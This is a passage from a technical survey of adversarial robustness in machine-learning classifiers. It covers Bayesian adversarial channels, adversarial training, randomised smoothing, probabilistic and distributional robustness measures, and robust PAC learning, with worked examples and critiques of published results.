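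Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\xi$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature that controls its strength. At $T=0$ this is PGD, because taking the logarithm of a positive loss doesn't change the sign of its gradient. If the defender instead fixes $p$ as a Gaussian and skips the search, the objective becomes training on noisy images, as in smoothing. The same objective thus covers the training stage of both main defences, but not the vote used in smoothing.

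The gains in accuracy were small. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Dong and colleagues raised accuracy under the worst of several attacks from 48.26% to 50.56%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87%. Their advantage over PGD training under 100-step PGD was 2.3 percentage points, but shrank to 0.8 when both methods used early stopping and better settings.

Robey and colleagues report 85.0% clean accuracy and 50.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for PGD training. Their method also adjusts the weight on clean images during training to keep the clean loss below a limit. With that weight fixed, robust accuracy was at most 49.5%. Robustness also fell when they raised the noise coefficient $\sqrt{2\alpha T}$ above 0.0001, so it is unclear how much the random sampling contributed.

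Dong and colleagues limit their claim to new attacks under the same threat model. Both methods use the distribution to explore a set that the defender already knows, and it doesn't describe what any real attacker is likely to do.

### The adversarial channel

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Pablo Arce, Roi Naveiro and David Ríos Insua (2025) use the distribution to express beliefs about the attacker, as Gallego and colleagues did for classifiers, and extend the approach to regression, where a model predicts a number. Their framework centres on the adversarial channel, $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, the probability that the attacker turns the clean input $x$ into $x'$. The channel can depend on the network's weights $\theta$ because the attacker may know them.

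The defender can build a channel in several ways:

- Gaussian noise around $x$ assumes nothing about the attack method.
- An ordinary attack such as PGD becomes a distribution if the defender adds noise to its output or makes its settings random.
- A mixture picks one of several attacks at random each time.
- A second neural network can learn to produce harmful perturbations.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* draws only the budget at random, but a channel can express uncertainty about more than the budget. Arce and colleagues tested a mixture that adds only Gaussian noise 40% of the time and otherwise takes one gradient step with an L2 size of 1 before adding noise. The step raises one of three quantities, chosen with equal probability: the cross-entropy, the lead of a wrong label over the right one, or the entropy of the prediction, which measures the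 classifier's uncertainty.

The classifier is also Bayesian. It averages its predictions over a posterior distribution $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$, which measures how plausible each set of weights $\theta$ is given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The defender can account for the channel either at prediction time or during training.

### The defence at prediction time

This defence trains the classifier on clean data as usual. It assumes that the true label depends on the clean input, which the defender can't see, so it considers every clean input that could have led to $x'$:

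$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi\mid\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x',\theta,\phi}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

The parameters $\phi$ describe which clean inputs are common. By Bayes' rule, the inner average gives each candidate a weight in proportion to two things, how common it is and how likely the attacker is to turn it into $x'$:

$$p(x\mid x',\theta,\phi)\propto p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,p(x\mid\phi)$$

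Other defences of this kind, known as purification, restore a single clean image and classify it. Averaging over many candidate images keeps the uncertainty about which one is right.

Modelling all possible clean images is difficult, so Arce and colleagues use training images as the candidates. Suppose there are only two, a 7 at an L2 distance of 3 from the submitted image and a 1 at a distance of 4. A Gaussian channel with $\sigma=2$ gives them weights of 71% and 29%. If the classifier gives the label 7 a probability of 95% on the first image and 5% on the second, the final probability of a 7 is 69%. With $\sigma=1$, that probability is 92%. The submitted image only determines the weights, and the classifier never processes it.

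The offline version of this defence weights every network drawn from the posterior equally, while the online version gives more weight to networks for which an attack would be more likely to produce the submitted image. With a Gaussian channel the two versions are identical, because the noise doesn't depend on the network.

The calculation requires the probability that the channel would produce $x'$, which usually has no formula for attacks with many steps. The calculation is also slow. With five sampled networks and only 100 training images as candidates, the online version took 2.47 seconds per handwritten digit, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an undefended Bayesian network.

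### The defence in training

The alternative moves the work into training. It treats each training label as if it came from an imaginary attacked version of the image, and averages over the versions that the channel might produce:

$$p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]$$

Weights are plausible under this model if they give the right label a high probability on attacked images. Multiplying over the training data gives what Arce and colleagues call the robust posterior:

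$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before training. The model of clean images drops out of the calculation, so the defender needs neither that model nor the training data at prediction time, and predictions are as fast as usual.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q_\psi(\theta)$, here an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the parameters $\psi$ to bring it close to the posterior. It does this by maximising

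$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on attacked images, and the second keeps the weights close to the prior. The logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from a few samples, so Arce and colleagues swap the two operations. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the result is never larger:

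$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\psi)$$

The swap changes what the classifier learns. Suppose the channel produces two versions of an image with equal probability, and the network assigns the right label a probability of 90% on one and 10% on the other. The loss is $-\log 0.5=0.69$ under the original objective and 1.20 under the new one, so training puts more emphasis on the version that fools the network. Apart from the KL term, the new objective is the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the channel.

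A training step has four parts:

1. The program draws a set of weights from $q_\psi$.
2. It draws an attacked version of each image from the channel, using those weights wherever the attack needs a gradient.
3. It computes the cross-entropy on the attacked images and adds the KL term.
4. It updates $\psi$ to lower the total.

### Deriving adversarial training

Adversarial training follows from the robust posterior in three moves. Replace the channel with a point mass on the worst perturbed input in the allowed set $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ around each image:

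$$x_i^*=\arg\max_{z\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)}L(f_\theta(z),y_i),\qquad L(f_\theta(z),y)=-\log p(y\mid z,\theta)$$

The average over the channel now has a single term, and the log posterior becomes, up to a constant,

$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\log p(\theta)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{z\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)}L(f_\theta(z),y_i)$$

Next, keep only the most probable weights instead of the whole posterior. Finally, take a flat prior, which makes $\log p(\theta)$ a constant. Maximising what remains is adversarial training:

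$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{z\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)}L(f_\theta(z),y_i)$$

The algebra is correct, but it violates one of the model's assumptions. The channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ doesn't depend on the label, but the worst perturbation does, because the attacker chooses it to make the correct label less probable. Suppose a network gives labels A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and an attacker can move them by 30 points in either direction. The attack lowers A's probability to 30% if A is the true label, and B's to 10% if B is. A proper model's probabilities for the two labels would add up to 100%, but these add up to 40%.

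Training on such attacks can still work well, but the result isn't strictly a Bayesian posterior under the stated model. The same applies to any channel that uses the correct label to choose an attack, including part of the tested mixture. Arce and colleagues apply this standard to earlier work, proving that a 2018 method called Bayesian Adversarial Learning alternates between two distributions that cannot both come from a single joint distribution.

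### Deriving the smoothed prediction

Smoothing comes from the defence at prediction time. It also needs three choices: a single most probable set of weights, a flat prior over clean inputs, and a Gaussian channel $p(x'\mid x)=\mathcal{N}(x';x,\sigma^2I)$. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid x')\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x'-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This expression stays the same if $x$ and $x'$ trade places. A Gaussian for the attacked input centred on the clean one therefore becomes a Gaussian for the clean input centred on the attacked one, and the prediction is

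$$p(y\mid x')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(x',\sigma^2I)}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

The defender adds Gaussian noise to the submitted input and averages the classifier's outputs, much as in randomised smoothing.

Averaging the network's probabilities over noisy copies of an input can give a different prediction from the majority vote that Cohen and colleagues certify. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 55% on six copies and 5% on the other four. A wins the vote by six to four, but its average probability is 35%, so averaging predicts B. The two rules are guaranteed to agree only if the network is completely confident on every copy.

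More importantly, the derivation gives a prediction only for the submitted input, not a certified radius, which would cover every input within some distance. The Neyman–Pearson argument can give a certified radius for averaged probabilities as well as for votes, but it doesn't use a belief about the attacker.

The assumptions would also be strange as beliefs. Television static is as likely as a photograph under a flat prior. With a Gaussian channel, the attacker's changes would typically be as large as the smoothing noise, which is far larger than any perturbation the certificate covers. The smoothing proof does not require believing either assumption.

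### How much the framework unifies

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* presents adversarial training and smoothing as limiting cases of one framework, but the two defences come from different models. Labels depend on attacked inputs in the model behind adversarial training, and on clean inputs in the model behind smoothing. Arce and colleagues use an example with a single input feature to prove that these models generally give different predictions.

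In that example, $y$ is a slope times the clean input $x$, plus noise, and the attacker adds noise to $x$ to produce $x'$. Suppose the slope is almost certainly 2, and the variances of $x$, the attacker's noise and the noise in $y$ are all 1. The defender observes $x'=0$. The defence at prediction time treats $x$ as uncertain, with a variance of 0.5, so its prediction for $y$ has a variance of $1+2^2\times0.5=3$. The defence in training applies the slope directly to $x'$, so its prediction has a variance of 1. The two predictions agree for every input only if $x'$ determines $x$ exactly.

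Putting each channel into each model shows what the two defences have in common. With point estimates and flat priors, the combinations are:

| Channel | Used in training | Used at prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass on the worst perturbation | Adversarial training | Undoing the attack to recover the clean input |
| Gaussian noise | Training on noisy images | Averaging over noisy copies |

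Adversarial training and smoothing are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both the channel and the model. In practice, smoothing occupies both cells of the bottom row, since Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images before taking a vote. The derivation gives an average over a network with ordinary training, and that average would often be inaccurate.

The framework is still useful for describing both defences in the same terms. To use it, a defender must state what the attacker is likely to do, what the label depends on and which inputs are common. It also suggests intermediate methods that neither defence includes. But it doesn't make the two defences settings of a single classifier, and neither derivation adds a guarantee.

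### Results on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested their defences on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an L2 budget of 2, which is enough to erase four fully white pixels. In the table, the "one-step attack plus noise" and learned-channel defences were each trained on half clean and half attacked images.

| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | Entropy attack |
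|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 89% |
| Adversarial training baseline | 87% | 44% | 14% | 79% |
| One-step attack plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 93% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 94% |
| Learned channel | 96% | 81% | 60% | 93% |
| Online purification | 89% | 83% | 81% | 88% |

Arce and colleagues credit the stochastic channel for the gap between the baseline's 14% and the 67% achieved with one-step attacks plus noise. But the baseline also trained on one-step attacks, which is known to leave models vulnerable to multi-step attacks. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Robey and colleagues measured 13.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD after one-step training and 93.1% after multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues tested a model trained on one-step attacks, and its accuracy fell from 79.86% under a one-step attack to 0.12% under 20-step PGD.

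The noise may therefore have only repaired a flaw in one-step training, which would not mean that training on a distribution beats training on a properly computed worst case. Settling this would require a baseline trained on multi-step PGD at the same L2 budget. The existing baseline also lost nine points of clean accuracy and did worse than an undefended model under the entropy attack.

More elaborate channels added little. The mixture beat one-step attacks plus noise by three points, less than the latter's six-point standard deviation across three test sets. The learned channel doesn't require anyone to specify an attack method, but it did worse than the other two under PGD. Training it only on attacked images lowered its accuracy on clean images to 59%.

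Online purification did best under PGD, with 81% accuracy, but misclassified 11% of clean digits. Its negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 3.46 on clean images, worse than the 2.30 from giving every digit a probability of 10%. The mixture scored 0.22 on clean images and 2.88 under PGD. General-purpose attacks may understate purification's weaknesses, since the classifier receives only training images and the attacker has to target the weights assigned to those images. The paper describes no adaptive attack on purification.

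On regression tasks, the ranking of the channels changed with the dataset. Under PGD, the learned channel had a lower error than the mixture on wine quality (0.90 against 1.09) but a higher one on the energy efficiency of buildings (3.71 against 2.93). Both channels did far better than an undefended network, which had errors of 15.19 and 8.55 respectively. On Californian house prices, however, the mixture's error of 0.52 was higher than the undefended network's 0.43.

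Arce and colleagues conclude that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against "entirely different attack modalities not seen during training". The test attacks differed from the training attacks in their number of steps and the loss they raised, and they had a budget of 2, whereas training on the mixture used steps of size 1. But every test attack stayed within an L2 ball, so the experiments don't show what would happen if an attacker tilted the digits or drew a line across them.

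## Does a distribution say more than a set?

Replacing a perturbation set with distributions over it doesn't always change the defence. If the attacker may use any distribution on the set, the worst average loss equals the worst loss at a single point. Distributions change the result only when the defender rules some of them out, which usually means assuming something about what the attacker can or will do.

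### The point-mass argument

Fix a classifier, an input and its label, and write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss under perturbation $\delta$. If $\omega$ ranges over every distribution on the set $\Delta$, then

$$\sup_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}[\ell(\delta)]\;=\;\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\delta)$$

An average can't exceed the least upper bound of the values being averaged, so the left side can't be larger. It can't be smaller either, because a point mass on any perturbation $\delta$ has an average loss of $\ell(\delta)$.

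Wang and colleagues extend the argument to noise that can't depend on the image, so the attacker must use one distribution for all inputs. The worst distribution is again a point mass, this time on the perturbation that causes the most errors when added to every image. Researchers call this a universal perturbation.

Banning point masses from the attacker's distribution hardly helps the defender. A neural network's outputs vary continuously with its input, so if a perturbation makes a wrong label win by some margin, slightly different perturbations cause the same error. An attacker can spread a continuous distribution over these perturbations and still make the network fail every time. Wang and colleagues prove that continuous distributions are less harmful than the worst point when the harmful perturbations occupy no volume, but this case is exceptional.

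The defender therefore has to limit how concentrated or biased the attacker's distribution can be, and the result can depend heavily on that limit. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image weights of equal size. The worst perturbation in an L-infinity ball moves its score by 96 times the standard deviation caused by uniform noise in the same ball, because the worst perturbation pushes every value in the harmful direction while the noise mostly cancels out.

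Suppose the margin for one image is three standard deviations, so uniform noise causes an error about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the family also includes noise whose average at each pixel is 5% of the budget in the harmful direction, with a slightly narrower spread to stay inside the ball. That bias moves the score by 4.8 standard deviations and raises the error rate to 97%. A defender can rely on the 0.1% figure only if they know that the noise has no such bias.

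### Risks between the average and the worst case

One way to limit concentration is to start from a reference distribution, such as uniform noise, and ignore its rarest harmful outcomes. The tolerance that Robey and colleagues propose does this for errors. For a general loss, they use the smallest level $u$ that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$\min\big\{u:\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}(\ell(\delta)>u)\le\rho\big\}$$

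This quantity is hard to minimise during training, so they replace it with an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk. For a continuous distribution of losses, it is the average of the worst share $\rho$:

$$\min_{a}\Big\{a+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\max(0,\ell(\delta)-a)\big]\Big\}$$

The program draws random perturbations, adjusts the threshold $a$, and updates the network using only the losses above $a$. Finding $a$ is a convex problem in one variable, however complicated the network is, unlike the search for a worst perturbation.

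The conditional value at risk is also the highest average loss over a restricted family of distributions, those that make no outcome more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as the reference does. If the reference makes 100 perturbations equally likely and $\rho=5\%$, the attacker can give no perturbation a probability above 20%. The tolerance $\rho$ therefore limits how much the attacker can concentrate probability on the most damaging perturbations.

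Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two extremes differently. They raise the loss to a power $q$, average it, and take the $q$-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and for a smooth loss the value approaches the maximum. The measure also works for Gaussian noise, which has no largest perturbation and so no meaningful worst case.

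Suppose 3 of 100 equally likely perturbations have a loss of 5 and the other 97 have a loss of 0.1. The measures give:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 |
| Level exceeded by at most 5% of perturbations | 0.10 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 3.04 |
| Power average, $q=10$ | 3.52 |
| Power average, $q=100$ | 4.83 |
| Maximum | 5.00 |

A 5% tolerance ignores the harmful perturbations, while the average of the worst 5% still penalises them. Robey and colleagues object that a value of $q$ has no clear meaning for a defender, whereas $\rho$ is a share of perturbations. But that share depends on the reference distribution, which someone has to choose.

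Large values of $q$ are hard to estimate because random draws rarely hit the perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues draw perturbations with probability proportional to $\ell(\delta)^t$ times the reference density, raise $t$ gradually from 0 to $q$, and take the geometric mean of the losses they encounter. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $q=1{,}000$, plain random sampling gave 1.22 and this method gave 4.99. The table shows its estimates for pixel changes of up to 0.03 in L-infinity, and for small flips, rotations, rescalings and crops:

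| Network and perturbations | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pixels | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Noise-trained, pixels | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| PGD-trained, pixels | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary, spatial | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |

On pixel noise, the ordinary network has a lower loss than the PGD-trained network at $q=1$ but a higher loss from $q=10$ upwards. The noise-trained network still has a lower loss than the PGD-trained one at $q=10$, but no longer does at $q=100$. A defender choosing between these networks has to decide how much rare perturbations matter.

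For spatial changes, the estimate at $q=1{,}000$ is close to the worst loss found. For pixel changes, it is less than a third of the worst loss on the ordinary and noise-trained networks, and just over half on the PGD-trained one. A spatial change has only a few parameters, so bad combinations make up a noticeable share of the possibilities. A pixel change has 3,072 dimensions, so the worst perturbations occupy a tiny share of the ball, and a distribution that isn't aimed at them almost never produces one.

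Robey and colleagues' own results show the same gap. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and tested each image on 100 draws of uniform noise:

| Training | Clean | Random noise | Images right on at least 99% of draws | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Average of the worst share | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

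Their method does best on random noise and barely reduces clean accuracy. But the network is less than 1% accurate when an attacker searches the same ball for adversarial perturbations.

They prove that this kind of robustness can require very little loss of accuracy in high dimensions. For two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and uniform noise in an L2 ball, the gap between probabilistic robustness and the best clean accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed tolerance above zero, but does not vanish when the tolerance is zero.

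A random perturbation in high dimensions moves an input very little in any particular direction. At $d=3{,}072$, only 1% of perturbations in the ball move it more than about 4% of the radius in the direction that harms a linear classifier most. Protecting the classifier against 99% of the ball therefore requires only protecting it against every perturbation in a ball with about 4% of the radius. The trade-off with accuracy disappears largely because this requirement is so weak.

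### Distributional adversarial loss

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, restrict the family by listing its members. Each input $x$ has a family $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of distributions over altered inputs. The attacker picks one, and chance picks the altered input $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\;\Pr_{z\sim u}\big(f(z)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

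This is the worst average risk for the 0-1 loss. Their question is how much data a learner needs before the loss measured on training examples is close to the true loss. The answer depends on the VC dimension $V$ of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose there are two labels and at most $k$ distributions per input, and the learner draws $m$ perturbations from each. For the measured loss to be within $\tau$ of the true loss for every classifier in the class, with probability at least $1-p$, it is enough to have

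$$n=O\Big(\frac{V\log(mk/\tau)+\log(1/p)}{\tau^2}\Big)$$

clean examples, with $m$ of the order of $\log(1/\tau)/\tau^2$.

The number of distributions appears only inside a logarithm. Ignoring constants, $\tau=0.05$ requires about 1,200 draws from each distribution, and going from 10 distributions to 1,000 requires about 37% more clean examples. It also requires 100 times as many perturbed copies of each example, so computation grows much faster than the amount of data needed.

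The bound is also far from practical. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has a VC dimension of 3,073, so with 10 distributions the formula requires about 15 million examples, ignoring constants, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

The theorem's setting still differs from one with unrestricted perturbation sets. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Omar Montasser and colleagues, who showed that with arbitrary perturbation sets, a class of finite VC dimension may be impossible to learn robustly with any method that returns a classifier from that class. Learning is possible here because the list is finite. The same bound covers a set of $k$ possible points, because such a set is also a family of $k$ point masses.

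Ahmadi and colleagues handle infinite families by looking for a short list of representative distributions. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If every distribution in the family is within $\tau'$ of a representative, the learner can train on the representatives alone, and the error guarantee worsens by at most $\tau'$.

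An exact perturbation is a point mass, and two different point masses have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. No finite list of distributions can therefore come close to every exact perturbation in a norm ball. Adding noise makes neighbouring distributions overlap, so a few of them can approximate infinitely many.

A second condition allows representatives that are far away in total variation. It requires that the density of each distribution in the family never exceed the highest of the representatives' densities at any point. For example, two representatives might be uniform, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, with a 2% error rate on each. Noise that is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 has a total variation distance of 0.5 from both, so the first condition allows an error rate of 52%. But each half of this noise lies inside one representative at the same density, so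 the error rate can't exceed 4%.

### The link to smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only one representative per input, the Gaussian centred on the clean image. An attacker who moves the image by at most $r$ in L2 moves the centre of the Gaussian by the same amount. The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is at most $2\Phi(r/(2\sigma))-1$, the bound that Pinot and colleagues use for a randomised classifier. Training on noisy copies of clean images therefore also limits the error on noisy copies of attacked images.

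Here the defender adds the noise, so the restriction to Gaussians assumes nothing about the attacker. The remaining assumption is that the attacker moves the centre by at most $r$, which is an ordinary norm-ball constraint.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the base classifier mislabels 5% of the noisy copies of one image. The total variation argument subtracts the distance between the two Gaussians from the 95% vote. The smoothing theorem finds the worst classifier that is consistent with that vote. Their guarantees for the correct label are:

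| L2 size of the attack | Vote guaranteed by total variation | Vote guaranteed by the smoothing theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.82 | 36% | 50% |

Total variation thus guarantees the majority up to a radius of about 0.60, and the smoothing theorem guarantees it up to about 0.82. The total variation bound is looser because it assumes that the errors can gain as much probability as any event could. For an attack of size 0.60, the event that gains most starts with a probability of 27%. An event that starts at 5% can't gain as much, and the smoothing theorem's bound depends on this starting probability.

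An error rate of 5% averaged over all images would be a weaker guarantee than a 5% error rate on a particular image. At a radius of 0.25, total variation bounds the average error of a single noisy prediction at 25%. If that error were concentrated on some of the images, the majority vote could be wrong on almost half of all images. The learning theorem also doesn't identify those images, so it can't replace a certificate for each input.

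The defender doesn't have to keep the noise secret if a majority vote uses enough random draws. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a vote over draws fixed in advance can be nearly as robust as one over fresh draws, even against an attacker who knows all the fixed draws. The required number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For CIFAR-10 images with 256 brightness levels and a perturbation budget of 8/255, their formula gives about 87 million draws to cover inputs whose worst single-draw error is as high as 40%.

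They tested a version that needs less computation, using 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters. Its accuracy was 66.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.91% for a vote over 30 fresh sets of filters, but only 63.02% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the higher accuracy under it suggests that the attack worked poorly against the combined networks.

### Learning the worst distribution

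Wang and colleagues address a defender who knows the norm ball but has no distribution to put on it. Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, is the lowest probability of a correct answer over a family $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions inside the ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

This measures correct answers instead of losses, so the order of the three risks reverses. Adversarial robustness is lowest, and probabilistic robustness under any one distribution in the family is highest.

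"Non-parametric" describes the definition. To compute the measure, Wang and colleagues use a parametric family, mixtures of a few Gaussians. The estimator leaves the classifier unchanged and works like this:

1. A small network takes features of the image, its label, both or neither, and outputs the weights, means and covariances of the Gaussians.
2. The program draws samples from the mixture in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions, using a smooth approximation to the choice of Gaussian so that gradients can pass through.
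3. It enlarges each sample to the size of the image and squeezes every value into the budget.
4. It adds the result to the image and adjusts the small network to reduce the correct label's lead over its closest rival.
5. After 50 passes over the training images, it fixes the small network and counts correct answers on perturbed test images.

These are the results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Each figure is a share of the test images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation:

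| How the perturbation was picked | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Learned mixture of seven Gaussians | 76.3% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

Testing with the learned distribution reveals a weakness that testing with uniform noise misses. But the 76.3% is hard to interpret because of the point-mass argument. AutoAttack found a harmful perturbation for every image, so if the family contained all distributions on the ball, it would include those that put all their mass on these perturbations, and the true value would be 0%.

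Choosing Gaussians doesn't exclude the harmful distributions either, because a very narrow Gaussian is almost a point mass. Unless the defender sets a minimum spread, the figure stays at 76.3% in large part because of the low-dimensional space, the small network and the limits of the search, none of which describes an attacker.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of dependence confirms that the search falls short. A distribution that may depend on the image can always ignore it, so allowing this dependence can't raise the true minimum. They prove this themselves, but the estimates go the other way. The second column below comes from a version that builds perturbations directly in pixel space, and both columns use seven Gaussians:

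| What the distribution may depend on | Main estimator | Directly in pixel space |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| The label | 64.9% | 36.9% |
| The image | 84.2% | 69.0% |
| Both | 76.3% | 51.8% |

Allowing the main estimator to use the image raised its result from 73.3% to 84.2%. The search must therefore have missed image-dependent distributions that give results at least 10.9 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently gives lower values, but this is true of dependence on the label, not on the image.

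The pixel-space version produced much more harmful distributions in every row. Wang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because its training was unstable and required a lot of computation. Longer training also improves the search. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate with three Gaussians fell from 39% after 100 passes to 25% after 500 and was still falling.

They describe the measure as conservative, and it is more cautious than assuming uniform noise, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound. They acknowledge in the appendix that restricting the search to Gaussian mixtures can only leave the estimate at or above the true minimum, and incomplete training adds to the error. The same paper found distributions that give values below 76.3%, so a defender would be wrong to read that figure as a minimum.

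The estimate also takes more computation than testing the worst case. Fitting the distribution for ResNet-18 took about 69 seconds per pass, or nearly an hour for 50 passes, while AutoAttack took 30 seconds.

### When an average is the right target

Wang and colleagues intend their measure for background noise, sensor vibration and "unsophisticated random attacks". For a sensor, an average is the right target because nothing is searching for the classifier's errors. The manufacturer can measure the noise and exclude distributions on physical grounds. Tests might show that the noise has no bias above 1% of the budget, or that neighbouring pixels vary independently. The worst average is then more meaningful than one taken over seven chosen Gaussians, because it covers all the distributions that the measurements allow.

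The kind of dependence assumed should also match the source of the noise. Sensor noise may depend on the image, but it can depend on the correct label only through the image. The label-dependent estimate of 64.9% is therefore more relevant to an attacker who knows what the image shows.

Average robustness can also be an adequate measure against an unskilled attacker who gets only a few attempts. With enough attempts, random draws will find a harmful perturbation if a noticeable share of perturbations are harmful. A system that locks an account after five failures can therefore rely on the average, but a public image filter that allows repeated attempts can't.

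Average robustness over perturbations is the wrong target once an attacker can learn from the classifier's answers or inspect a copy of it. Robey and colleagues' network withstood random noise on most images, but PGD still defeated it on more than 99% of them. Restricting the attacker's distribution protects the classifier only if something enforces the restriction, such as the noise the defender adds in smoothing or a limit on the number of attempts.

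Even harmless noise may fall outside the assumed ball. Motion blur can change pixels near an edge by much more than 16/255. Wang and colleagues report that their measure follows natural corruptions more closely than fixed noise distributions do. But on Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 kept 53.2% of its correct answers under the learned distribution and 33.8% under the mildest motion blur setting.

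## What can be guaranteed when the perturbation set is unknown?

Every guarantee described so far requires the defender to specify or learn a perturbation set, or a family of distributions, in advance. Learning theorists have studied how much of this knowledge a defender can do without and what must replace it.

### Robust PAC learning

Their usual standard is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution and returns a classifier. It robustly PAC learns a class of classifiers if, given enough examples, the classifier it returns has, with probability at least $1-p$, a worst-case error rate within a tolerance $\tau$ of the lowest in the class. The number of examples may depend on the class, $\tau$ and $p$, but the same number must be enough for every data distribution.

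Suppose the best classifier in the class errs on 10% of inputs under attack. If the allowed excess error is $\tau=5\%$ and the allowed probability of failure is $p=1\%$, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of returning a classifier that errs on at most 15% of inputs under attack. Many theorems assume the easier "realisable" case, in which some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack.

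Without an attacker, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension $V$ is finite. The learner can return the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Adversarial training instead returns the one that makes the fewest errors when those examples are attacked. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that adversarial training can fail however many examples there are, even if the learner knows the perturbation set and can search it perfectly.

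### A class that no proper learner can learn

A proper learner must return a classifier from the class. A small version of the 2019 construction shows why this can be a handicap. Take three images, A, B and C, whose perturbation sets don't overlap and whose correct label is always +1. The class contains three classifiers, one for each image. Each classifier labels every input +1 except one altered version of its image.

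The data distribution contains only two of the three images, and the learner doesn't know which. If its one training example is A, it can reject the classifier with a flaw on A, but it has to guess between the other two classifiers. Half the time it picks the one with a flaw on the other image in the data, and an attacker then succeeds on half of all inputs.

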